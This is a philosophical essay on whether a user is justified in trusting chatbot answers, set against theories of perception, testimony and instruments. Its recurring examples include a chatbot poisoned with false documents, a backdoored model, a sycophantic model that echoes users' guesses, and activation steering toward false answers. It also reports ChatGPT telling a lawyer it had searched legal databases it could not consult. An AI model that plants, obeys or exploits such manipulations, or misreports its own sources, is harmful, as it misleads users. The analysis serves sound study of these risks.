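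### How a hijacked experience loses power

Siegel, in *1. An epistemic puzzle*, introduces the subject of her 2017 book *The Rationality of Perception* with a version in which Jill fears, for no good reason, that Jack is angry. Jill follows common sense in believing her eyes, and it is hard to say what else she should do. Yet it is also hard to see how an unreasonable fear could become reasonable just by changing how Jack's face looks. Siegel concludes that it is not reasonable for Jill to believe her eyes, even though it seems so to her. Her explanation, which she outlines in *2. (Ir)rational perception*, has roughly four steps:

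1. Jill's unreasonable fear makes Jack look angry to her.
2. It does so through a kind of inference, which reflects on how rational Jill is, just as her reasoning does.
3. A poor inference reduces its conclusion's power to justify further beliefs.
4. So the angry look gives Jill less justification for believing that Jack is angry than such a look normally would.

Because none of these steps requires Jill to be aware of the inference, Siegel thinks that her hijacked experience can lose power without a defeater. *Experience and Epistemic Structure* explains the difference using a baseline, which is the support that an experience of a given kind normally provides. A defeater would take away support that the experience had first given Jill, whereas on Siegel's view the experience gives her less than the baseline from the start. In *Replies to Begby, Ghijsen, and Samoilova*, Siegel contrasts Jill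 with someone who is afraid of running out of mustard, opens the fridge and sees a jar. This person's fear has not shaped what she sees, so her experience gives her the full baseline and shows her that the fear was unfounded.

Mentalists can accept this account because Jill's fear is part of her mental life, but accessibilists cannot accept it when reflection would not reveal the fear's influence. In one of Siegel's more serious examples, a man with racist attitudes sees a black boy in a playground as a much older teenager with a gun. If the experience gave him full justification, his prejudice would have produced good evidence for itself.

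### Huemer's and Lyons's replies

Huemer thinks that Jill is justified. He compares her to someone who has unknowingly caused her own hallucination. Suppose she ate a strange mushroom and now hallucinates a cat on the stairs. As long as she has no reason to suspect this, she seems justified in believing that there is a cat. Something is still wrong in Jill's case, and other defenders of the view have tried to say what. Chris Tucker suggests that she is justified but blameworthy, and that she lacks something other than justification that knowledge requires. Matthew Skene suggests that Jill is irrational but her belief is not, and that critics confuse the two.

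The comparison shows that a person can cause her own error and still be justified, but it does not quite answer Siegel, because eating a mushroom is not an inference. She considers a similar comparison, in which a random "zap" from outside gives someone an experience of a red cube. She leaves open whether such an experience would justify a belief in the cube, but argues that vanity, confusion and dogma are unlike zaps because we hold people responsible for them. Lyons objects to Huemer's side for a different reason. People who engage in wishful thinking usually don't know that they are doing it, because what they want to be true seems true to them. If that were enough to justify Virgil, it would justify ordinary wishful thinkers too.

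Lyons's own explanation is that an influence on perception is harmful exactly when it makes the perceiver less reliable. Jill would have seen anger whether or not Jack was angry, and Virgil would take any yellowish rock for gold. Lyons argues that a bad origin is not enough to make an influence harmful, using the example of two friends who expect to see snakes while walking in the woods. The expectation makes one friend's visual system register a snake on weaker resemblance, so she sees snakes that are not there. It makes the other's check for snakes earlier and more often, but by the same strict standard, so she spots real snakes that other people miss. Her beliefs about those snakes are justified even if she had no good reason to expect any. In ordinary reasoning, by contrast, an unjustified premise makes the conclusion unjustified, so Lyons concludes that perception is not much like inference.

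Siegel, in *3. Weakening the power of experience*, replies that reliability cannot explain why circular reasoning is bad. If someone infers Y from X and then uses Y to become surer of X, her reasoning is circular, but the process that strengthened her belief in X seems just as likely to lead to truth as the process that produced it. This seems right, but the snakes are still a problem for Siegel because the two arguments concern different faults. An unreliable process too often leads to false beliefs, while circular reasoning counts the same evidence twice, and a process can have either fault without the other.

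### Ana's eyes and the chatbot's history

All these arguments are about human perception, so they apply to Ana only by analogy. Her visual experience is normal, since her fears, hopes and beliefs don't affect how the screen looks to her.

Another of Siegel's examples concerns early microscope users who believed that sperm cells contained embryos, some of whom claimed to see the embryos. Siegel imagines one whose microscope works properly but whose belief makes him see an embryo. Suppose instead that a prankster had drawn a tiny embryo on the slide. People with no theory of reproduction would have seen it too, and their eyes and minds would have been working well. Ana is like these people, because any fault in the fine-tuned chatbot's answer arose before the answer reached her. How much of the argument about Jill applies to Ana depends on whether the chatbot is a tool she perceives with, like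 the microscope, or an object she perceives, like the slide.

### The chatbot as an extension of her senses

People who wear hearing aids hear voices through them, usually without working out from the device's output what someone said. Suppose a stranger secretly adjusts a man's hearing aid so that "fifty" sounds like "fifteen", and a shopkeeper then tells him that something costs fifty dollars. Dogmatism implies that the man has justification for believing he heard correctly, because he has no reason for doubt and the adjustment only affects his experience, as sunglasses would. A guard watching a live camera feed would be in the same position if someone had altered the software to remove intruders from the picture. If Ana's chatbot extends her senses in this way, she has justification for believing any of the four without knowing how accurate chatbots are.

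Parts of Siegel's argument carry over to the hearing aid. A bad history has changed how things seem to the man, and he cannot tell. But the cause is a zap from outside, a stranger's adjustment, rather than an unreasonable fear of his own. He has not inferred anything from it, so it does not reflect on his rationality. Some philosophers think that a device can become part of a person's mind if he relies on it closely enough. Even then, the adjustment would be more like Truetemp's implant than Jill's fear, because another person would have changed his mind's workings. The idea is also more plausible for a hearing aid worn all day than for a chatbot that Ana asks one question.

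Lyons's test carries over more easily, because reliability does not depend on whose mind an influence came from. The fine-tuned chatbot is like the walker who sees snakes that are not there. The backdoor does not make Ana less reliable while the trigger is absent. If the steered chatbot's vector favours 350 °F for everything baked, the chatbot is a little like Virgil, because it is as undiscriminating about baking as he is about rocks. Steering that made a chatbot more accurate would pass the test. An inaccurate chatbot that nobody had altered would also pass, because the test only compares reliability with and without the influence. A reliabilist therefore also needs a minimum standard of accuracy that applies even to unaltered chatbots.

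The comparison with a hearing aid is weak, however. If the shopkeeper had said "sixty", the man would have heard "sixty", because the device responds to what she says as she says it. The chatbot is not responding to any cake or oven. Its answer depends on its training, Ana's question, the system prompt and, if it uses sampling, partly on chance.

Ana's experience is also different, because it looks to her as if the screen displays "350 °F", but not as if cakes bake at that temperature. Pryor's official view covers only what he calls perceptually basic propositions, which we seem to perceive directly and not by perceiving something else. He allows that training can add to these, so that someone might learn to see directly that a painting is expressionist. But perceptually basic propositions concern observable properties of objects, and a general rule about cakes doesn't describe an observable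 property of anything on Ana's screen.

The comparison would fit better if a blind man used a model on his phone to describe whatever was in front of the camera. The descriptions would change as he turned, and with practice he might stop noticing the words. If someone tampered with that model, he would be in nearly the same position as the man with the hearing aid.

### The chatbot as something she perceives

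Pryor's example of a fuel gauge fits Ana better. A driver sees that the gauge reads "E" and immediately believes that the car is out of fuel. He may not reason his way to this belief, but its justification still depends on his justification for believing that the gauge reads "E" and on what he knows about cars and gauges. Similarly, Ana may read "350 °F" and immediately believe it, but her eyes alone justify only a belief about what the screen says. To be justified in her belief about the oven, she also needs background knowledge about chatbots. So although Pryor and Kriegel disagree about whether perception itself needs support from background beliefs, they could agree that Ana's belief about the oven does.

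Huemer's principle applies to more than what we perceive. For beliefs that rest on other beliefs, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related view that requires the person to justifiedly believe the premise, the premise to seem to her to support the conclusion, and her to have no defeaters. Ana meets all three conditions if the chatbot's answer seems to her to support 350 °F. These conditions are lenient, since someone who reads the temperature in tea leaves could also meet them if the leaves seemed to her to be good evidence and she had never come across a reason to doubt them. Anyone who thinks that Ana is better justified than the tea-leaf reader must appeal to something beyond these conditions, such as what Ana knows about chatbots.

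Little of Siegel's argument about perception applies here. No unreasonable mental state of Ana's has affected how the screen looks to her, so seeing "350 °F" gives her full support for believing that this is the chatbot's answer, just as seeing the jar does for the person looking for mustard. The claim that a poor inference weakens its conclusion still applies, but the inference here is Ana's own, from the chatbot's answer to a conclusion about the oven. Its quality depends on how well she reasons and whether she is justified in trusting chatbots. The false documents do not make her reasoning worse, just as a stuck needle would not make the driver's worse.

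If Ana trusts chatbots only because she does not want to look for a cookbook, her inference is equally poor whichever of the four chatbots she asks. Unlike some versions of reliabilism, Siegel's argument therefore cannot distinguish the fine-tuned chatbot from the unaltered one, although it can distinguish a careful Ana from a wishful one.

### When Ana's own guess comes back

Siegel's worry about circles applies almost unchanged to a chatbot trained to agree with whatever its users suggest. Suppose Ana guesses that cakes bake at 450 °F and asks the chatbot whether that is right. It says yes because she suggested it, and she becomes surer. This is the gossip circle with the chatbot in Jack's place. Ana's eyes are working normally, but the chatbot has repeated her own guess to her, and it looks like independent evidence. The problem is the same whether we think of the chatbot as an extension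 of her senses or as an object that she reads. If the chatbot stores notes from earlier conversations, she may even have forgotten the guess by the time she hears it again, like the Jill who forgot what she had thought about Jack.

The same chatbot shows why reliability may not be the only thing that matters. Suppose a professional baker uses it, and 90 in 100 of her guesses are right. The chatbot agrees with every guess, so 90 in 100 of its answers are right too. But because it would agree whether her guess was right or wrong, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves her odds of being right at 9 to 1. Her experience of baking may well justify her belief, but the chatbot adds nothing to that justification. Siegel takes a similar view of a case in which Jill has good grounds for believing that Jack is angry, because he left her an angry note. Her belief is justified, but when it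 makes him look angry to her, that look gives her no further reason to hold it.

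## Comparison with testimony and instruments

Ana needs more than good eyesight to be justified in believing the chatbot's answers about ovens. She would also need more than good hearing if a pastry chef told her the temperature, and more than good eyesight if she read it off a dial. Philosophers discuss the chef as a case of testimony and the dial as an instrument, and they disagree about how to classify chatbots.

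### Whether hearers need reasons to trust

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, testimony happens whenever one person tells another something. The main dispute is about what the hearer needs in order to be justified in believing it.

Reductionists think a hearer is justified in believing testimony if and only if she has positive reasons to think it reliable and no undefeated defeater, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*. The positive reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. Her justification then reduces to perception, memory and inference, because she hears the words, remembers that such words have usually been true, and infers that these are true too. The view goes back at least to David Hume. Its supporters worry that a weaker requirement would entitle people to believe any random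 blogger they had no reason to doubt.

Global reductionists require reasons for thinking that testimony in general is reliable. Such reasons are hard to get. Someone who checks Alice's claim by asking Bill must then check Bill, and few people have time to confirm much history or medicine for themselves. Reliability also varies by subject, since most people are accurate about which music they like and less accurate about politics. Local reductionists therefore require only reasons for trusting this speaker on this occasion. If a friend has announced several new puppies and been right each time, his record is a reason to believe him about the next one. But a three-year-old surely learns from her parents, even though she has hardly any such evidence about them. A traveller also seems justified in believing a stranger's directions to her hotel, though she knows almost nothing about him.

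Non-reductionists think that hearers have a default right to believe what people tell them unless they have an undefeated defeater. Thomas Reid, who held an early version of this view in the eighteenth century, believed that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth, to believe each other, and to sense when not to believe. Jennifer Lackey's best-known objection involves a notebook that aliens drop in front of someone. It seems to be in English, and it reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The person has no reason to doubt the report but also no reason to trust it, and believing it would be irrational.

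Hybrid views place requirements on both the hearer and the speaker. On one such view, the hearer needs only enough reason that relying on the speaker is not irrational, but the speaker must actually be reliable.

These theories concern human speakers, so applying them to chatbots is an inference. If the default right covers chatbots, Ana is justified whichever of the four she asks, because she has no defeater. If she needs positive reasons, the verdict depends on what she has seen for herself. Earlier answers that she tested in her own kitchen would count, but a friend's recommendation would count only if she had her own reasons to trust the friend. The hybrid view does not give the same verdict on all four, because nothing Ana does can make up for the fine-tuned chatbot's unreliability. Most users now know enough about chatbots to be in a better position than the finder of the notebook,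 unlike someone who had never heard of chatbots and found one running on an abandoned laptop.

### Monitoring the speaker

A default right to trust would be less risky if hearers caught most false statements. Elizabeth Fricker has long demanded that hearers monitor speakers for signs of dishonesty or incompetence. In *Unreliable Testimony*, she works out what this monitoring has to achieve if knowledge requires reliability. People lie and make honest mistakes, so a hearer might easily come across a false statement. To gain knowledge from others, she needs a filter that would stop her from believing any false statement she might easily have encountered. The filter can be a conscious judgement about the speaker or a process she never notices. A hearer whose neighbours never say anything false meets the standard without effort.

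Ana doesn't meet this standard in the second version of her case, because she might easily have asked the fine-tuned chatbot and believed its answer of 450 °F. By this standard, she doesn't know the right temperature even if she happened to ask the unaltered chatbot, much as Henry doesn't know that he is looking at a barn. She could still be justified, since the standard is for knowledge. Fricker also comes to doubt that knowledge always requires so much.

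Whether people have good filters is partly an empirical matter. Psychologists have generally found that people in experiments are poor at detecting lies from a speaker's behaviour. Fricker replies that in everyday life people can also use what they know about who is likely to be honest and well informed, which these experiments do not test.

Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, calculates how much a filter could help with an unreliable chatbot. Let *a* be the probability that the chatbot's statement is true. Let *b* be the probability that the user judges a statement correctly, believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a statement is true, given that the user believes it, is

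P(true | believed) = ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.9, the result is about 0.93, so a user with a good filter can form mostly true beliefs from a mediocre source. If a fine-tuned chatbot gets 40% of baking questions right, a baker whose *b* is 0.9 would be right about 86% of the time when she believed it. But Ana doesn't know how hot ovens should be. If her judgement is no better than a coin toss, *b* is 0.5 and the result is 0.4, the same as if she had no filter.

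Iizuka leaves open whether the filters people use on each other work on chatbots. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, offers a hypothesis for researchers to test about why they might not. It builds on Dan Sperber and colleagues' theory of epistemic vigilance, which holds that people continually check what others tell them for reasons to doubt it. Fluency and helpfulness take effort for a human to produce, so they are evidence about the speaker. A chatbot really is fluent and helpful, but it produces these qualities with almost no effort, so they carry much less information. Maynard calls them "honest non-signals" and suggests that they get past people's vigilance. Chatbots may also seem competent and trustworthy despite having nothing at stake, users may leave evaluation to the chatbot itself, and training may favour flattery. Maynard also speculates that sophisticated users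 could be more vulnerable than others.

*A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, by Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, makes the related argument that chatbots invite unwarranted trust by seeming human. ChatGPT's replies appeared word by word, as if somebody were typing them, and chatbots call themselves "I". Even if this account of the psychology is wrong, the fine-tuned chatbot can write "450 °F" as confidently as the unaltered one writes "350 °F", so a filter that relied on manner would treat the two answers alike.

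### Whether a model can testify

Many philosophers deny that chatbots testify. In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) identifies three assumptions behind this view: a testifier must intend to testify, must be open to assessment as a rational and responsible agent, and must be something people can trust, not merely rely on. Chatbots seem to meet none of these conditions. Sanford Goldberg observes that when a computer gives out false information, people blame the programmer or their own use of the program, not the computer. Annette Baier adds that someone we trust can betray us, which no machine can do.

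Some definitions of testimony don't require an intention to convey information. Lackey counts an act of communication as testimony if the speaker reasonably intends it to convey some information, or if a hearer reasonably takes it to convey that information. Ana's chatbot seems to meet the second condition. But Lackey also holds that testimonial beliefs come from persons, so chatbots still don't qualify as sources of testimonial belief.

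Freiman proposes a separate category, AI-testimony, with three conditions. The output must express a proposition, the system must generate and deliver it with no other human directly involved, and it must seem to the user like something a human would say. All four of Ana's chatbots meet these conditions, so the category gives her no reason to prefer one to another.

Responsibility matters most on the assurance view of testimony, which Richard Moran and others defend. As *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios* (Álvarez and Espinosa 2024) summarises it, the speaker vouches for the truth of what she says, and this assurance justifies the hearer's belief without being evidence. When the pastry chef tells Ana to use 350 °F, he takes responsibility for that being right, and she can hold him accountable if the cake burns. If a chatbot has no intentions and cannot take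 responsibility, it cannot vouch for anything, so even the unaltered chatbot gives Ana no justification of this kind. The company behind it could offer its own assurance, but that would hardly cover changes a stranger had secretly made.

Ana could still treat the answer as evidence. Álvarez and Espinosa point out that the assurance view also has a problem with human speakers. People often deceive each other, so its defenders need to explain when someone's word is good enough.

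Fricker's example of a railway announcement suggests that a source can be useful without testifying. She calls such announcements "fake testimony" because they sound like a person making statements when nobody is. Yet she accepts that a traveller who discovers this need not lose her basis for believing the train times. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, argues that philosophers should stop adjusting the concept of testimony to fit AI and instead treat a chatbot as if it were a human testifier wherever the two are alike in the ways that matter to the question. One difference is tampering, since no stranger can secretly rewrite a person's memories.

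### Reading a chatbot as an instrument

Ana might instead treat the chatbot as she treats a thermometer. On Ernest Sosa's account of instruments, as Iizuka presents it, the instrument must be reliable in the situation, and the user must have a non-arbitrary basis for assuming that it is, such as having seen it work or having heard from others that it does. Sosa does not demand such a basis for trusting the senses, which he calls "a gift of natural evolution" (quoted in Freiman 2023, *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*). He also thinks that testimony presupposes instrumental knowledge, because we can learn what is in other people's minds only through instruments such as language.

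Ana probably has a basis for assuming that chatbots are reliable about simple questions. But the fine-tuned chatbot is unreliable about baking, so it fails Sosa's other requirement, and her belief is unjustified even if it happens to answer 350 °F. The verdict on the steered chatbot depends, as it did for process reliabilists, on whether "the situation" covers questions about cakes or about baking in general.

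Tyler Burge, a non-reductionist about testimony, requires less evidence. In a 1998 paper on computer proofs, he argued that a mathematician can be entitled to rely on a computer's result without first gathering evidence that the computer is reliable. The best-known computer proof showed that four colours are enough for any map, and it involved more cases than anyone could check by hand. Burge holds that people are entitled to accept anything intelligible that someone or something presents to them as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to. He reasons that an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, even if the rationality behind it belongs to the machine's makers, and that a rational source is generally a guide to truth.

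Burge's principle would entitle Ana to believe any of the four chatbots. But the false sentence about baking at 450 °F is as intelligible as a true one, and whoever planted the false documents was not trying to give correct oven temperatures. Burge could reply that human liars are intelligible too, and that hearers may still trust people until they have a reason for suspicion. That seems reasonable as long as such tampering is rare. If it became common, Ana would need a reason to think that her own chatbot had not been tampered with.

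Freiman thinks that chatbots fit neither the category of instruments nor that of testimony. Accounts of instruments deal with pointers and lights and neglect the content of sentences. Accounts of testimony do address that content, but they assume a human speaker. He therefore proposes a third category, technology-based belief, which lets philosophers examine the content of a chatbot's statements without treating the chatbot as human. Iizuka objects that nobody has yet worked out when technology-based beliefs are justified.

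Iizuka instead classifies beliefs by how the user takes the output. A user who takes it at face value regards the chatbot as a testifier, while one who infers something else from it regards the chatbot as an instrument. Suppose someone sets her clock ten minutes fast to avoid being late. When it reads 1:55, she believes that it is 1:45, and her belief is justified even though the clock is always wrong. She needs the clock to be stable, meaning that its output has a constant relation to the world. She couldn't learn the time from a clock that was sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast.

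The same user can do this with a person. Iizuka imagines a man who sees every colour as its opposite and therefore says the sky is yellow. A researcher who has studied him can hear this and justifiably believe the sky is blue. Similarly, if Ana knew that a chatbot gave every baking temperature 100 degrees too high, she could read "450" and justifiably believe 350. But she takes the answer at face value, so on this classification her justification depends on how reliable the chatbot is and how well she filters. Even a user who knew about the false documents might struggle to correct for them, because their effect on the model's answers may be uneven.

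### Familiar ways of judging a source

Since Ana cannot look inside the chatbot, she has to judge it some other way. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus considers five methods people use to judge websites and unfamiliar writers, and argues that nearly all of them fail with chatbots.

People often rely on a source's authority. Magnus thinks that a chatbot can't have any, because it models only what people write and has no independent connection to the world. One of his examples is two lawyers whom a judge fined for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. ChatGPT had told one of them that it found the cases in legal databases, which it couldn't consult. The argument shows that a chatbot has no first-hand knowledge of cooking, for example, but not that it must be unreliable about it. If most recipes are right, a good model of recipes will usually be right too.

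A writer's style can also be a sign of knowledge, since someone who can write like a physicist has usually learned some physics. Style is a much weaker sign in a language model, which learns to produce text that resembles what experts write. The plausibility of the content is more useful, but mainly for rejecting claims. A baker, for example, could reject 450 °F as absurd. Magnus argues that sounding plausible is little reason to believe an answer, because a chatbot does not reliably mark the difference between an assertion and a guess.

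Calibration means testing a source on questions you can already answer, then trusting it on others. This often works with a human expert, since it would be a coincidence if his knowledge ran out exactly where yours did. But ChatGPT gave Magnus fairly good answers about the argument from inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, and often terrible ones about a closely related but obscure thesis. Tampering makes calibration less reliable still, because whoever does it can choose which subjects it affects, so Ana could test the fine-tuned chatbot on capital cities and learn nothing about its advice on cakes.

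The last method is to consult several sources and believe only what more than one of them supports. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots is little better than asking one. That view is too pessimistic about the second version of Ana's case, where any of the other three chatbots would have contradicted the fine-tuned one, but it would be right if all four had learned from the same false documents.

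His examples come from a version of ChatGPT available in 2023, so they don't show how often newer chatbots make mistakes. The points about style and calibration matter even if mistakes are rare, because they concern whether a user could tell which answers are wrong.

### Stella, Bertha and Tom

Moran bases trust in testimony on the speaker's assurance, and Magnus bases it on the speaker's knowledge and sincerity. Lackey argues that reliable words can be enough. Philosophy Now's review of her book *Learning from Words* discusses one of her examples, a devout Christian teacher called Stella. Stella's faith leads her to reject the theory of evolution, but she thinks her job is to teach what the evidence supports. After consulting good sources, she tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe this, so she doesn't know it, but Lackey holds that the pupils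 come to know it because what Stella tells them is reliable.

The example challenges the view that a speaker can only pass on knowledge she already has. Some defenders of that view reply that someone earlier in the chain, such as whoever wrote Stella's sources, has the knowledge, and that it reaches the pupils through Stella. If this reply works, it may also work for the unaltered chatbot, which learned from recipes by people who knew how to bake. It would not help when the fine-tuned chatbot repeats a false document, since nobody in that chain knows that cakes bake at 450 °F.

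Lackey's case of Bertha is closer to a manipulated model. Bertha is a compulsive liar, and a surgeon alters her brain so that her lies and her mistakes cancel out. When she sees a deer, she believes it is a horse, and she then says she saw a deer because she intends to deceive. Her beliefs about what she sees are mostly false and her statements are insincere, but the statements are reliably true. Lackey thinks people who have good reason to rely on Bertha can gain knowledge from her.

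If she is right, it doesn't matter for Ana's justification whether a chatbot has beliefs. Tampering as such wouldn't be a problem either, since a surgeon deliberately changed Bertha's brain. The steered chatbot is still a poor match for Bertha. Bertha would have said "giraffe" if she had seen a giraffe, but strong enough steering toward 350 °F could make the chatbot give that answer for meringues too. A chatbot would be a better match if fine-tuning had raised every baking temperature it gives by 100 degrees and steering lowered them all by 100. Both changes are distortions, but together they produce the right answers for cakes, bread and meringues.

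This kind of reliability can be fragile. If either of Bertha's faults disappeared, she would start saying false things in the same tone of voice. The doubly altered chatbot would do the same if an engineer switched off the steering. On Fricker's standard, the possibility of such a change prevents a listener from having knowledge only if the change might easily have happened and the listener's filter would not have caught it. Bertha's brain might stay as it is for decades, but software is usually easier to change.

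Lackey thinks that a speaker's words must be reliable and that the hearer must also have some reason to rely on them. Even if the aliens' notebook were perfectly accurate, the person who found it would have no idea that it was. Ana's general experience of chatbots may give her the reason she needs, but it cannot make the fine-tuned chatbot reliable.

Another speaker, Tom, grew up in a community where every teacher and cookbook gave 450 °F as the temperature for cakes. When Ana asks him, he tells her what he sincerely believes. If justification depends on how reliable a speaker's words are, Tom is a worse source than Bertha, even though he is honest and she is lying. The assurance view favours Tom because he is sincere. Álvarez and Espinosa describe a third view, on which testimony passes the speaker's evidence on to the hearer. Ana could then inherit whatever evidence Tom has, but Bertha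 has no good evidence for her own beliefs and doesn't believe what she says.

The fine-tuned chatbot is more like Tom than like an ordinary liar, because it gives the wrong temperature as a result of learning from false texts. But Tom may notice that his cakes keep burning and correct his mistake. The chatbot's weights are fixed and it never sees how the cakes turn out, so its answer will stay wrong until somebody retrains or otherwise corrects it.

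### Deferring to an AI

Some AI systems are more accurate than human experts. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) argues that even then, a system's answer shouldn't replace a person's own reasons. The argument for replacement is that if a system has a better record than you, mixing your reasons with its answer will only make you less accurate. Lange rejects replacement partly because a good record makes a system look infallible when it isn't. Users also usually can't reconstruct the system's reasons, so if they discard their own, they have nothing to fall back on.

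On Lange's account, the system's answer carries great weight but is added to the user's own reasons. The user should defer by default, and should withhold or reconsider deference in any of four situations:

1. The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
2. Evidence suggests that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
3. A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
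4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The default applies only when a system is in a better position than the user and the user correctly recognises this. Lange thinks few current systems qualify, because a system would need sustained accuracy in its domain, continuing checks, and a way for users to notice when one of the four situations arises. Narrow medical imaging systems that have passed rigorous clinical trials come close.

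A general-purpose chatbot may well not qualify as an authority on baking. But suppose experts had tested Ana's chatbot on baking and found it excellent before somebody fine-tuned it on the false documents. She would have no evidence of errors, no conflicting authority and no views of her own about ovens, and her question would seem to fall within the tested domain. She could notice no reason not to defer to the chatbot, although it would no longer be an authority on cakes.

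A professional baker would be better protected, because she could weigh the chatbot's answer of 450 °F against years of experience. But if she had agreed to let the chatbot's answers replace her own reasons, she would have to ignore the burnt cakes she remembered.

### What keeps human speakers honest

When the traveller asks a stranger for directions, she can judge him by more than his appearance, because she knows that people generally disapprove of lying and that he probably has nothing to gain by it. Álvarez and Espinosa argue that such social norms are a large part of what makes testimony trustworthy. A speaker who is caught lying loses her reputation and other benefits that depend on trust. A doctor who misses a common disease may be taken to court. Paul Faulkner, whose theory they discuss, adds that a hearer who trusts a speaker expects her dependence on him to give him a reason to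 be honest.

The chatbot itself has no such stake in honesty. Álvarez and Espinosa cite Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, who argue that a speaker can be sanctioned only if listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn think that generative AI can meet the first two conditions but not the third. Developers can train a chatbot to make fewer false statements after users complain, but the complaints don't harm the chatbot.

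Sanctions can still fall on people. A company that might lose customers or face a lawsuit has a reason to make its chatbot accurate, which gives Ana some reason to trust the unaltered chatbot. This protection is weaker against secret tampering, because the company may not know about the change and the person who made it won't lose his reputation unless he is identified. Threats meant to make the chatbot "honest" wouldn't help either, just as they wouldn't help with Tom, who is already honest. Sanctions would have to reach whoever supplied the false documents.

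Reputation works better for chatbots than for human speakers in one way. As Iizuka points out, ChatGPT has had more than 100 million users, who can repeat each other's questions and share any oddities. No human speaker has that many listeners. But Schneider's point about new versions applies to reputation too, since the model that answers Ana may not be the one that earned the reputation. A chatbot with a backdoor could also keep a good reputation, because millions of people might use it without ever typing the trigger.

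## Steering a model toward an answer

Several theories yielded no firm verdict on the steered chatbot because the description of the case leaves open whether the vector that steers it toward 350 °F for cakes also does so for bread and meringues. How far a vector's influence spreads is an empirical question. Researchers have studied it mostly while trying to control models' behaviour or make them more truthful, so applying their results to Ana's chatbot is an inference.

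### How steering works

A common method begins with two sets of texts that differ in one respect, such as cheerful and gloomy sentences. A researcher runs both sets through the model, records the activations at one layer and averages them for each set. The steering vector v is the difference between the averages:

v = average activation for set 1 − average activation for set 2

Whatever the two sets share, such as ordinary grammar, roughly cancels out, so v should mostly reflect the difference between cheerful and gloomy text. When somebody asks the model a question, added software changes the activation h at the chosen layer to

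h′ = h + mv

where the number m sets the strength of the push. A positive m pushes toward the first set and a negative m toward the second. The software adds the same mv whatever the user asks.

In May 2024, Anthropic let the public try a steered model for 24 hours. The company had found millions of "features" in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, each a combination of neurons that becomes active when the model processes a particular concept. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes the demonstration, in which the company turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When users asked how to spend $10, the chatbot recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Willison (2024), in *Golden Gate Claude*, reports that when he asked for names for a pet pelican, the first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

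Steering toward the bridge changed answers to many questions that had nothing to do with bridges, which made it easy to notice. Steering toward 350 °F could change answers about everything baked without Ana noticing, because she asks only about cakes and the answer looks normal.

### Steering as a change of starting point

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general account of steering. Like putting examples of a behaviour in the prompt, steering makes a model more likely to behave that way by changing how strongly it "believes" in an underlying concept, such as a personality it might adopt. "Belief" here means a probability that the researchers infer from the model's answers, so the account doesn't require a model to have beliefs as people do.

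Their formula is

log odds = am + b + γN^(1−α)

The odds are the probability that the model answers in line with the concept, divided by the probability that it does not. The constant b is the log odds without steering or examples. Each unit of steering strength m adds a to the log odds. N is the number of examples in the prompt, γ reflects how much they count, and α makes each further example count for less than the one before.

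If b is −3, the model shows the behaviour about 5% of the time without steering or examples. Steering that adds 3 to the log odds raises this to 50%, and steering that adds 6 raises it to 95%. A small increase in steering changes the rate a lot when the rate is near 50%, but hardly at all when it is near 0% or 100%.

To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues used five personas, including a psychopathic one and one that believes life has no meaning. They showed models various statements and asked whether the model would say them. "Yes" fitted the persona for half of the statements and "no" for the other half, so a vector that only favoured "yes" would not have produced the persona. They varied the steering strength and gave the models up to 128 examples. On held-out data, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the actual probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with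 about 8 billion weights. The fit was about as good for two other models of similar size and for a 70-billion-weight version of Llama.

In Bayesian terms, they treat the examples as evidence and steering as a change to the prior, the probability the model assigns before considering any evidence. This helps explain what is wrong with the steered chatbot, since an engineer who raises its prior for 350 °F makes it more likely to give that answer without giving it any evidence about ovens. An engineer who had looked up the temperature would have a good reason for the change, but the vector would still push the chatbot toward 350 °F if the recipe called for a different temperature.

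The formula describes only averages over many prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that a vector that works on average can have no effect, or the opposite effect, in individual cases. Vectors also often fail on prompts unlike those used to build them. In Bigelow and colleagues' tests, very strong steering pushed answers toward an equal split between yes and no, even after many examples of the persona. One small model, phi-4-mini, showed no clear response to steering. Most of their tests concerned personas, for which there is usually no correct answer.

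### Steering toward a false answer

A 2026 blog post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, tested whether steering could make Google's Gemma 3 models give a false answer to a factual question. The author used Anthropic's Claude to build a steering vector from the difference between "owl" and "hawk" in a sentence about caracaras, which are a kind of falcon. The author then asked each model what type of bird a caracara is while increasing the steering strength, and used five simple programming tasks to check how much the steering damaged the model in general. At some strengths, the smaller models called the caracara an owl but could still do much of the programming. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the false answer.

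This suggests that steering a capable model into a specific falsehood may be hard, but the test was very small. The author tried only one question on models of every size. The author tried two more on the three smaller models, and the range of workable strengths again shrank as models grew. The author thinks the reason may be that larger models retrieve facts through more layers and with more redundancy, so a single vector is less able to override them. The author also acknowledges possibly not being very good at steering. Commenters objected that the author had tried only the simplest method, and one reported using a different method on Gemma 3 models of up to 12 billion weights without finding a clear limit.

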